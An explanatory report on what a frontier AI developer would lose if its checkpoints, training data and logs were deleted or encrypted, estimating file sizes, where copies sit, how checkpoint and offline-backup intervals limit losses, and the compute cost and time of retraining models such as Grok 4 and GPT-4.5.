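# What it would cost a frontier AI developer to lose its checkpoints, datasets and training logs

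## What a developer stores, how large it is, and what counts as destroying it

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do at the time. These companies spend billions of dollars a year on chips and staff, and much of what they get for it is stored as files: the models, snapshots of models in training, training data, human ratings of the models' answers, and records of the experiments that led to each design. An attacker with access to the company's storage could delete these files, as could an engineer who mistyped a command. The loss would depend on which files were deleted, whether copies remained, and how much of the work behind them could be repeated.

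Here, a wipe means the deletion, overwriting or irreversible encryption of stored files, by an attacker or by accident. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and withholds the key, counts if the victim never recovers the key. Destroying the key to files that the company itself keeps encrypted also counts, because it makes petabytes of data unreadable without altering the files. Theft alone does not count, because the company still has its files, and neither does an outage that leaves the files intact.

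The best-known security study in the field, by the American non-profit research organization RAND (2024), is about theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and are enough to run it. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the team identified 38 distinct attack vectors and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. RAND restricted the work "exclusively" to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. Security specialists separate confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the files) from integrity (nobody can alter them unnoticed) and availability (the owner can still use them). A wipe destroys availability, which RAND acknowledged was important but left outside its scope.

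RAND's conclusions about theft do not carry over to destruction. A thief needs only one copy of a model, whereas somebody who wants to destroy it has to reach every copy. RAND considered the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, a help to the defender, because a large file is slow to smuggle out and easier to spot. Size gives no such help against deletion, which moves nothing out of the building. RAND considered the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, harder to keep secret than the weights, since many employees know it and an engineer could memorize it. For the same reason, it is very hard to destroy. Holding few copies of a model helps against thieves but makes a total loss more likely.

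RAND chose to concentrate on weights because they condense the computing, data and methods that went into a model. Someone who steals them needs only the architecture and enough computing to run the model. A developer whose weights are wiped has to produce them again. RAND put the computing behind GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip on which most AI training runs) and cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are for early models and assume that the developer still has its data and methods.

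### The files and what depends on what

Training turns data into weights in stages, and each stage produces files. The company first collects raw data, including crawled web pages, books, code, images and video, some of it bought and some generated by the company's own models. Engineers filter this data, remove duplicates and mix the rest in chosen proportions to make the curated dataset. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, trains a new model on the curated dataset using thousands of chips for weeks or months. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a snapshot that normally holds the weights and the optimizer state, the extra numbers that let a run continue smoothly from where it stopped.

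Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. It uses two kinds of file that depend heavily on human work. Preference data records which of two or more model answers a person judged better. A reinforcement-learning environment is a task with a grader, such as a programming exercise with tests that check the solution. The model attempts the task repeatedly, and each attempt leaves a sample, which is a record of the prompt, the model's reasoning and the result. Throughout these stages, the company also accumulates logs of every run's measurements, the settings the team chose and the runs that failed.

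A developer can rebuild later files from earlier ones, but not the reverse. It can remake the curated dataset from the raw data and the filtering code, retrain the model on the curated dataset, and repeat the post-training with the preference data and the environments. It can't recover the training corpus from finished weights. A curated dataset lacks the pages that the filters removed, so a team that wants to try a better filter needs the raw files. If the weights survive but the optimizer state is lost, training can resume, though it will go less smoothly until the optimizer rebuilds its state.

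A developer earns money from the last file in the chain, the final weights. If it kept only those, it could continue serving customers and adjusting the model, but it would have great trouble making the next one. Logs are outside the chain because no training run uses the logs of an earlier one. The people who decide what to run next do use them, and without them would have to rediscover which alternatives had already failed.

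### Sizes

The table's figures are calculated from stated assumptions, since developers seldom publish the sizes of individual files. A terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes (GB), and a petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. Weights take one or two bytes per parameter (a learned number), depending on the number format. Checkpoints take about twelve, because training software commonly keeps each weight at four bytes and the usual optimizers add two running averages per weight, also at four bytes each. With an optimizer that keeps only one average, the total would be eight. A token, which is a word or a piece of one, takes about four bytes whether the company stores it as characters or as a 32-bit number. The assumptions for pages, images, video, comparisons, tasks and metrics are round numbers that show only the scale.

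| File | Arithmetic | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 or 2 bytes each | 1–2 TB |
| One full checkpoint of that model | 12 bytes per parameter | 12 TB |
| 100 checkpoints kept from one run | 100 × 12 TB | 1.2 PB |
| Curated text, 15 trillion tokens | 4 bytes each | 60 TB |
| Raw web crawl, 10 billion pages | 100 KB each | 1 PB |
| 1 billion images | 500 KB each | 500 TB |
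| 10 million hours of video | 1 GB an hour | 10 PB |
| Preference data, 1 million comparisons | 10 KB each | 10 GB |
| 10,000 reinforcement-learning environments, each with the software it needs | 1 GB each | 10 TB |
| Metrics of one run: 1,000 quantities over 1 million steps | 16 bytes a reading | 16 GB |

The first rows fit RAND's description of frontier weights as terabytes in size. For text, the only outside check is a rumour, repeated by RAND, that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB.

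The video in this table is a million times larger than the preference data, but size is a poor guide to how hard each would be to replace. Much of the video may still be online. The preference data would fit on a memory stick, but someone had to read two answers and choose between them for each of its million comparisons.

Company-wide totals are larger. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's data platform held over 600 PB in 70,000 datasets in January 2026 and had more than 3,500 internal users in engineering, product and research. By May it held 1,500 PB in 90,000 datasets, according to *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (ByteByteGo, 2026), a newsletter article based on an interview with Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data platform engineering.

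These totals include much more than the training material that OpenAI could lose. The January figure equals fifty thousand checkpoints of 12 TB, or ten thousand copies of the 60 TB text corpus, so most of it must be something else. The examples in Xu et al. are tables of product use, covering weekly users of ChatGPT, daily users of its image generator, and an apparent dip in one feature that turned out to be a logging fault. Databricks, a data-software company whose platform OpenAI runs on two clouds, lists ChatGPT telemetry, API analytics, security monitoring and internal decision support among the uses. Neither total comes with a breakdown, and losing all these tables would hurt the business in ways that have little to do with training models.

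Chenghong M.'s *How OpenAI Built a Research Data Platform on Snowflake* reports on an OpenAI talk of June 2026. According to the talk, the research data OpenAI keeps with Snowflake, a data-warehouse firm, had grown from single-digit to tens of petabytes in twelve months, and reinforcement-learning samples made up over 70% of it. The report is one attendee's notes, drafted with the help of an AI model, so the numbers are uncertain. Even at 99 PB, the Snowflake store would be less than 7% of the 1.5 exabytes, if that total includes it. That share may grow, since the speakers expected the store to reach hundreds of petabytes by the end of the year.

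Developers also store system logs. OpenAI processes over 9 PB of them a day, according to *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a case study from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source infrastructure software. Keeping all of them would fill 1.5 exabytes in less than six months, but OpenAI samples the logs before storing them, so the amount it keeps is smaller, probably much smaller. Most log lines record what a machine was doing at a given second. A research team would badly miss the measurements from its experiments, but these take up far less space, as the last row of the table suggests.

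### Where the copies sit

Checkpoints and training data normally sit on storage close to the training cluster, with further copies in a cloud provider's bulk storage. The accounts that run training jobs must be able to write to this storage, and often to delete from it so that they can clear out old checkpoints. A careless command or a stolen administrator's password would endanger this storage first.

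Serving machines also hold copies of the weights. Each group of machines that answers users' requests has to load them, so a widely used model exists in many copies that would survive a wipe confined to training storage. These surviving copies contain no optimizer state, and a company may have rounded their weights to one byte per parameter, which is good enough for answering questions but makes them a worse starting point for more training. They also exist only for models in service, so there is no serving copy of a half-finished run, and usually none of the pretrained model from which post-training began.

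Much of this equipment belongs to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's models from machines over which OpenAI has no operational control, and Epoch AI guessed that Microsoft's share of this computing could add about 25% to OpenAI's own. These machines must hold the weights of the models they run, and an attacker with only OpenAI's credentials probably couldn't reach them. Their copies may be the safest ones of the released models, although OpenAI's contracts would determine whether it could get the files back from its partners. xAI ran mostly on its own data centres in Memphis at the end of 2025 and presumably had fewer copies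 in outside hands. A developer that has published its weights can recover them most easily, by downloading a copy from someone else.

Some apparent duplicates may not survive a wipe. ClickHouse, which makes the database behind OpenAI's logs, describes a cluster of 90 shards (slices of the data) with two replicas each. Replicas protect against a failed disk, but a delete command from an authorized account normally applies to both, so they amount to one copy in a wipe. OpenAI's move between clouds may have left a second copy. Tang's team moved 600 PB to a second provider in about two months, using a purpose-built system to keep tables in sync between the two providers during the changeover. If OpenAI kept the old files afterwards, it has a separate but increasingly outdated second set. However, it moved because it was running out of capacity at the first provider, which gave it little incentive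 to leave hundreds of petabytes there.

Developers keep some research records with outside vendors. Snowflake says OpenAI uses its service for "experiment tracking, analytics, and testing". Storing the records with a vendor does not put them beyond reach, because OpenAI's own staff have accounts there. Snowflake caps a row at 16 MB, so OpenAI trims longer samples, keeps the full record in bulk storage and leaves a pointer in the row, according to Chenghong M. If the tables were wiped, the samples would remain as files that nobody could search until someone rebuilt the index, while wiping the bulk storage would leave pointers to missing files. Anthropic also appears to have a dedicated research store. A job advert that Lockwood quotes describes a Research Data Platform team whose tools manage the data for training and evaluating its models.

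Data contractors, the firms that recruit people to rate answers and write tasks, may hold a copy of what they delivered. How long they keep it depends on agreements that neither side normally publishes. RAND observes that developers often scrape pretraining data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so those sources serve as a loose sort of copy. None of the copies described so far is strictly offline, meaning that the accounts and networks used in daily work cannot alter or delete it. The weights on partners' machines come closest, but they are there to serve customers, so they last only as long as the product does.

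### Measuring a loss

The loss of any of these files can be measured in three ways. Compute is the chip time needed to redo the work, in GPU-hours, which convert into dollars at a fixed price. Calendar time is the number of days until the company is back where it was. The third measure, work that cannot be redone, covers anything that more compute or time would not restore, such as a person's choice between two answers from a model that no longer exists, a web page that its owner has since taken down, or the record of a failed run on a cluster that the company has dismantled. People can spend time and money producing substitutes for many of these, but the substitutes will be different data. This kind of loss is therefore better counted in items and months of effort, with a description of how a replacement would differ, than in dollars.

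Calendar time needs its own column because a developer can't always recover lost time by spending more. Suppose a developer must repeat thirty days of training on 10,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI processor of 2023, which takes 7.2 million H100-hours. With 40,000 chips and perfect scaling, the same work would take 7.5 days and cost the same amount, but the developer would have to find the other 30,000 chips. In spring 2026 that was close to impossible on the open market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers contacted had sold out of clusters as small as 64 chips, and that customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September. A developer would more likely take the chips from its own experiments or its paying users, which would cause delays elsewhere. Compute and calendar time measure the same event here, so adding a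 price for the delay to the price of the chips could count part of the loss twice.

A developer whose checkpoints are wiped has to repeat all the training done since the newest surviving copy. A run on the same 10,000 chips uses 240,000 H100-hours a day, which costs $600,000 at $2.50 per H100-hour. If the wipe happens on day sixty and the newest surviving checkpoint is three hours old, the company repeats $75,000 of computing. If the attacker reached every recent checkpoint and the newest survivor dates from day thirty, the company loses a month and $18 million. If no checkpoint survives, the run starts over, at a loss of two months and $36 million. If the curated dataset is gone too, the company also has to rebuild it from the raw data, or collect the data again if that was destroyed as well. Frequent saving therefore protects the company only if a recent copy is somewhere the wipe can't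 reach, and if the files that go with it, such as the code and the record of which data the model had already seen, also survive.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour (10th to 90th percentile) for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed and slower connections. The middle of that distribution is about $2.12, so the $2.50 used here is on the high side, but prices have since risen. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would raise the middle to roughly $2.75 and the top to $3.90. SemiAnalysis found one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October.

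Other evidence points to lower prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of $1.60 an hour for listed on-demand offers, in a group that mixes the H100 with older and cheaper chips. Large customers also pay less than the market rate. Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing at $16 billion in 2025. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew that year from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100 chips). An average of one million for the year implies a price of about $1.80 an hour per H100-equivalent.

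A developer that owns its chips, or has already signed for them, might pay nothing extra to repeat a run. But it would lose whatever else it could have done with those chips, and the rental price is a fair estimate of that loss. If the rental price is the full 30% above $2.50 per H100-hour, or $3.25, the thirty-day loss rises from $18 million to $23.4 million. Repeating the run would still take 7.2 million H100-hours and a month.

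## How checkpoint intervals limit the loss from a training run in progress

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware breaks. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips must finish a step and exchange results before any of them can start the next. When one chip fails, the job stops, the software loads the newest checkpoint on a working set of machines, and the chips repeat whatever they had done since that save. The standard formula for how often to save accounts only for hardware failures. Because a wipe destroys the checkpoints themselves, limiting the damage from one requires a different schedule.

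### Choosing the interval

If the chips pause while they write out their state, each save costs time. Call the pause δ, the training time between saves T, and the mean time between failures M. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, T/2. With one failure in every period M, repeated work takes up a fraction T/(2M). The total overhead is

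δ/T + T/(2M)

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, so the best interval is

T = √(2δM)

The Young–Daly interval is the time between saves that minimizes the combined time spent saving and repeating lost work. John Young derived it in 1974, and John Daly later refined it. With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the interval is the square root of 2 × 1 × 180, or about 19 minutes. The overhead is then about 10.5% of the run, half of it saving and half repeated work. Saving twice as often or half as often raises the overhead only to about 13%.

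Daly's version, quoted in *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016), includes the restart time R: T = √(2δ(M + R)) − δ. In the example, a ten-minute restart shortens the best interval from 19 minutes to 18.5. Restarting also takes up R/M of the run, here 5.6%, whatever the interval. Both versions assume that failures are detected immediately. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the same square root from lost time and finds that the best interval is longer when errors are detected late.

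*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the developers of Ling-1T, an open model with a trillion parameters, minimized the same sum, measured in minutes lost per day, and saved every 48 minutes. That would be the best interval for a run with one-minute saves and a failure every 19 hours.

### Failures and saves in practice

Later papers usually cite the case of Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes of settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

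*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for running AI clusters, covers a much smaller run in more detail. The run trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 504 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025. Saves took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds and the run failed about once every 56 hours, so the best interval was between 45 and 60 minutes. The team saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run, but losses rise slowly past the best interval, so this used up only 2.2% of the run instead of 1.3%. The average failure destroyed just under an hour of work, and reloading the checkpoint and the data took another 33 minutes. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 TB, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter, close to the twelve assumed earlier.

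Larger clusters fail far more often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs on 9,600 chips at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two cluster sizes at Meta. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers a run on TPUs, the company's own AI chips, spread over several data centres. In the table, useful time is the share of elapsed time in which the run made progress.

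| Run | Chips | One interruption about every | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, two runs (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 12 h and 6 h, counting manual restarts | up to 97% |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 3 h | over 90% |
| Meta, later run (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.5 h | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest cluster (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 18 min | 44% if every failure restarts the whole job |
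| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | less than half an hour | 93.4% |

Salpekar and colleagues calculated the 44% for conventional recovery. The intervals for the ByteDance runs and for Meta's 32,000 chips come from dividing the time by the reported incident counts or rates.

Cluster size doesn't explain all the differences in failure rates. At the per-chip rate that Salpekar and colleagues measured on 32,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 50 minutes, but they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Meta has reported a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs of 1,024 chips, a figure that *TrainMover* (2024) repeats. Lablup's run, on half as many chips, went seven times as long between failures.

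Teams also differ in how many old checkpoints they keep. Storage use on the cluster that Lablup studied grew by about 510 TB over 55 days, during which the run saved 523 checkpoints. If checkpoints account for all of that growth, the team kept roughly three quarters of them. The K2 team trained an open model with 65 billion parameters on 480 chips and saved 360 checkpoints, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, advises keeping only the last three when training by reinforcement learning.

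Teams that keep older checkpoints can go back to a point before something went wrong. A faulty chip may produce wrong numbers without stopping, which engineers call silent data corruption. In the 32,000-chip run, Meta traced 37 interruptions of this and similar kinds to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. On Google's earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, after which the team had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. If a team kept only three checkpoints, saved ten minutes apart, even the oldest would contain the damage by the time the team found the fault.

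### Recovery from the memory of other machines

At 100,000 chips, saving to storage and restarting stops working well. With a one-minute save and a failure every 18 minutes, the Young–Daly interval is six minutes and the overhead is a third of the run. Restarts add to that, since a full restart at that size takes up to ten minutes even after heavy engineering effort. The 44% in the table covers only the restarts, not the steps that the chips would have to repeat. Saving faster is also difficult, which *FFTrainer* (2025) attributes to the size of checkpoints and to the network that carries them to storage, which often has less bandwidth than the one linking the chips for training.

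Google trained its first Gemini models at a scale where periodic saving to storage could not have kept the run productive, according to *Gemini* (2023). The company instead kept redundant copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, and when hardware failed, the affected machines recovered from an intact copy. The share of useful time on the largest job rose from 85% to 97%, despite the greater number of chips.

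The copies exist because large runs divide their chips into groups called replicas. Each replica holds the whole model and trains on its own share of the data, and the replicas combine their results at the end of every step so that they stay identical. Salpekar and colleagues describe how a broken replica is replaced. The replacement fetches the latest weights and optimizer state from the healthy replicas, through their machines' ordinary memory, while those replicas go on training. At the end of the step the replacement contributes a result of zero, and the combined result brings it up to date with the others.

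To test this, the Meta team trained a model with several trillion parameters on 98,000 H100s, arranged as twelve replicas in four buildings, and deliberately killed one replica. The run stalled for about three minutes instead of ten. Assuming one failure every 18 minutes, the team calculated that useful training time would rise from 44% to 80%. The 80% estimate is based on one failure in one short test, although some of the stall came from a software fault and a power-control mechanism that the team has since addressed. Google's Gemini 2.5 run lost only tens of seconds per interruption and continued at about 97% of full speed while the failed part recovered.

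ByteDance reached a similar result with a different method. Each machine sends its part of the state to a partner that is unlikely to drop out of the run at the same time, and keeps further copies on its own disk. The transfers run in the gaps between other communication. In a test on 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues cut the pause for each save from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the Young–Daly interval for a pause that short is 21 seconds, about the length of one of Meta's training steps, so it makes sense to save at every step.

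Checkpoints held in memory can't fully replace those written to storage. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, found that recovering from in-memory checkpoints on 64 chips, with standby machines prepared in advance, took 88 seconds, 53 of them spent repeating lost steps. If a cluster of 131,072 chips failed every 14 minutes, as other researchers have projected, delays of that length would take up 10.6% of the run. The system Kim and colleagues propose keeps the working state alive when a training process crashes, so the replacement process can continue without going back to an earlier step. This works only if the hardware is still usable, and after more serious failures the system falls back on ordinary checkpoints. Meta's run also still writes its state to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, in case the whole system has to reboot.

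### When a wipe reaches the storage but not the run

If somebody deletes every stored checkpoint while training continues, the chips still hold the current weights and optimizer state. The team can write a fresh checkpoint and lose no progress, though the older checkpoints are gone. A 12 TB checkpoint would take five minutes to write at 40 GB a second, the average Lablup measured during saves, or six seconds at the 2 TB a second that Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could sustain. The team must save the file somewhere the deletion can't reach, and the training machines' own disks would do at first. In the Llama 3 run, no chip's share of a checkpoint exceeded 4 GB.

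The run has to keep going until that write finishes. If failures strike at random, a synchronous run that fails every three hours on average has an 85% chance of lasting another 30 minutes, compared with 19% for one that fails every 18 minutes. Keeping replicas of the state in memory improves these odds greatly, because the state is lost only if every replica fails. Google and Meta adopted replicas to save time after hardware failures, but replicas also give a team longer to react to a wipe.

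The wipe alone may stop the run. Wan and colleagues recorded 1,104 errors from one distributed file system over three months, and they save checkpoints to memory partly because storage failures can hang or crash a run. A run whose checkpoint folder has vanished might stop at its next scheduled save. Engineers who notice the deletion could switch off saving until they have a new destination. But people responding to an intrusion often isolate or shut down the affected machines, and doing that to the training cluster would erase the last copy of the model. An attacker who controls the job scheduler could also cancel the run.

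An accident is therefore less dangerous than an attack that deletes the same amount of data. A faulty clean-up script that deletes a folder of checkpoints would not normally affect the chips, so the run can continue and the team loses little if it notices in time. The loss becomes large when the stored copies disappear and the run also stops, and an attacker can cause both.

### The interval between offline copies

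Saving every 19 minutes protects a run against broken chips, but it does little against a wipe if all the checkpoints are in the same storage. The checkpoints Lablup studied, for example, were all on one storage system connected to every training machine, so deleting the files there would have removed them all unless the team had a copy elsewhere. Copies in the memory or on the disks of the training machines don't help if an attacker can reach those machines too.

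After the wipe, the developer can count only on its offline copies. If the wipe also stops the run, the developer can lose at most the training done between two offline copies, however often the run saves checkpoints elsewhere.

A run on 100,000 H100s, about the size of Meta's test, uses 2.4 million H100-hours a day. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that costs $6 million a day.

| Offline copies | Most training lost | H100-hours | Cost |
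|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 day | 2.4 million | $6 million |
| Every week | 7 days | 16.8 million | $42 million |
| None, wipe at the end of a 90-day run | 90 days | 216 million | $540 million |

With regular copies, the average loss is half the maximum if the wipe comes at a random moment. An attacker who knows the schedule can cause a larger loss by striking just before the next copy. The maximum also depends on how long each copy takes to get out of the attacker's reach. If that takes six hours, a daily schedule leaves up to 30 hours of training exposed, and the maximum loss rises from $6 million to $7.5 million. Each copy also has to include the record of which data the model has seen. Meta's system writes this record to a small file at every step because its researchers require the run to use each batch of data exactly once.

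Nobody knows how often a wipe of this kind will happen, so the value of the copies depends on a guess. Suppose the chance during a 90-day run is one in a thousand, and the wipe is equally likely on any day. Without offline copies, a wipe loses 45 days of training on average, or $270 million, so the expected cost is $270,000. Weekly copies reduce that to $21,000 and daily ones to $3,000. Most of the benefit comes from having any regular offline copies. If the chance is one in a hundred, all three expected costs are ten times larger. These figures exclude the cost of making the copies, which a later section estimates.

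The $540 million is probably somewhat high even for a total loss, provided the code survives, because engineers improve a run's software while it is going. In ByteDance's two runs, the chips ended up working 1.25 and 1.58 times as fast as they had at the start. If the speed had risen evenly over 90 days, a second run using the final code throughout would take about 81 or 73 days, respectively, and cost roughly $490 million or $440 million.

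Restarting adds to all of these figures. The ten minutes that Meta needs to restart a job on about 100,000 chips cost some $42,000, a negligible amount here. Recovery from an attack takes longer, because the company has to find out how the intruder got in, rebuild trusted storage and accounts, and check that the offline copy loads and trains normally. Each idle day costs another $6 million. A three-day recovery would cost $18 million, three times the most that a company making daily copies could lose in training. Such a company would probably gain more from rehearsing a restoration than from copying every few hours. It could also reduce the cost by using the idle chips for other work, if enough of its systems still work after the attack.

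### Why reinforcement-learning runs differ

In a reinforcement-learning run, some chips use the current model to generate attempts at tasks, others score the attempts, and the rest use the scores to update the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a 512-chip run organized this way. A generating machine that fails can reload the weights and restart in under a minute, and a scoring machine is just as easy to replace. Only the machines that update the weights hold state that can't be recovered from elsewhere. Their checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state, the step counter, the state of the random-number generator and a pointer to the stored samples.

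The textbook advises saving every five to ten minutes to local disks, with a second copy going to shared storage in the background. Its rule of thumb is four to eight hours between failures, far less than the 56 hours Lablup measured on a pretraining cluster of nearly the same size. With a 30-second save and a failure every six hours, the Young–Daly interval would be 19 minutes, but saving more often still makes sense if the writing happens in the background and hardly interrupts training.

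A wipe that stops the updating machines may leave the generating machines running with a recent version of the weights in memory. The team could copy those weights and resume from them, but would have to rebuild the optimizer state. This fallback is a by-product of how such runs work, and it lasts only until somebody shuts down or restarts the generating machines.

If the run has to go back to an older checkpoint, the samples generated since then are of limited use, even if the files survive. They came from versions of the model that no longer exist, and many training methods need samples from the current version. The machines that generate and score samples have to repeat their work along with the machines that update the model, so the loss includes the time of every chip in the run. Adding chips may not shorten the repeat much, since some tasks involve running slow software or waiting for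 tests to finish.

A reinforcement-learning run starts from finished pretrained weights. If those weights survive a wipe, the developer loses at most the reinforcement learning, which is about $150,000 of computing in the textbook's example of 512 chips over five days. Frontier developers may use far more chips, and the loss grows in proportion. If the wipe also destroys the pretrained weights, the developer has to repeat pretraining before restarting the reinforcement learning.

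## Retraining a finished model: the compute, the weeks, and how the result differs

A developer that has lost every copy of a finished model has to train it again. The cost depends on how many FLOPs (single additions or multiplications) the training takes, how fast the chips perform them, and the price of an hour of chip time.

### The chip-hours and their price

Developers seldom publish the FLOP count of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives a rule of about six operations per parameter for every token of pretraining, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. By this rule, a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI lists for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.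 When these sizes are secret, Epoch AI estimates from the number of chips and days, or less precisely from benchmark scores.

Denain and Wu turn a FLOP count into money with this formula:

hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = hours × price per hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H100 using 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that speed a run achieves, which stays well below 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

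The largest training run with a published compute estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quoted that figure from Epoch AI in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026. At 30% utilization, the formula gives 468 million H100-hours, which cost $1.2 billion at $2.50 an hour. That is 195 days on 100,000 H100s, or 39 days on 500,000 if the larger cluster works as efficiently.

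| Utilization | H100-hours | Days on 100,000 H100s | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2.50 | Cost at $3.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | 390 | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 30% | 468 million | 195 | $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | 117 | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.1 billion |

Epoch AI's guide gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining because they price the work on H800s, which have slower connections. The lowest price is the bottom of their price range, and the highest is the top of that range plus the 30% rise of early 2026.

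Epoch AI has also estimated the resources behind Grok 4 directly, and its figure is about half as many hours, 246 million, at a cost of $490 million. Both the hours and the FLOP count can be right if utilization was 57%, which is above the typical range, or if the chips did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. One of them may also be wrong, since both come largely from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. At $2.50 an hour, 246 million hours would cost $615 million, so $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion is a reasonable range for repeating this run.

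Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks one token at a time, which uses only a small part of their peak speed. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for this stage in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. If a fifth of Grok 4's operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilization and the rest were pretraining at 30%, the total would double to 936 million H100-hours, with reinforcement learning taking 60% of them. Two models with the same FLOP count can therefore need very different amounts of chip time to replace.

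Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give 185 million H100-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with every input at the low end and $1.2 billion with every input at the high end.

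Other cost estimates for GPT-4.5 differ. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million for pretraining as an illustration, but says in a footnote that the real cost was probably slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, which the formula converts to 60 million hours and $150 million. When Epoch AI tested inference from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The $390 million estimate deserves more weight because it is based on satellite images of the cluster and approximate dates for the run.

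More recent runs may be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take 2.3 billion H100-hours and cost $5.9 billion at the same utilization and price. But the largest models are not always the best. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its compute.

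### Where the chips would come from

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table show how long each would take to complete 468 million H100-hours of computation.

| Developer | Capacity in H100-equivalents, with 90% range | Days using every chip | Days using a quarter of them |
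|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11 | 45 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 12 | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 16 | 66 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 20 | 78 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 32 | 127 |

Capacity has grown since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expected the leading developers' capacity to roughly quadruple again during the year. Training runs have grown too, so the number of days each one takes may not have fallen much.

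No developer could use every chip for retraining, because it also has to serve users and train other models. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so retraining on a quarter of its chips would have taken half of its research capacity. A developer would have to decide whether retraining the old model was worth delaying the next one.

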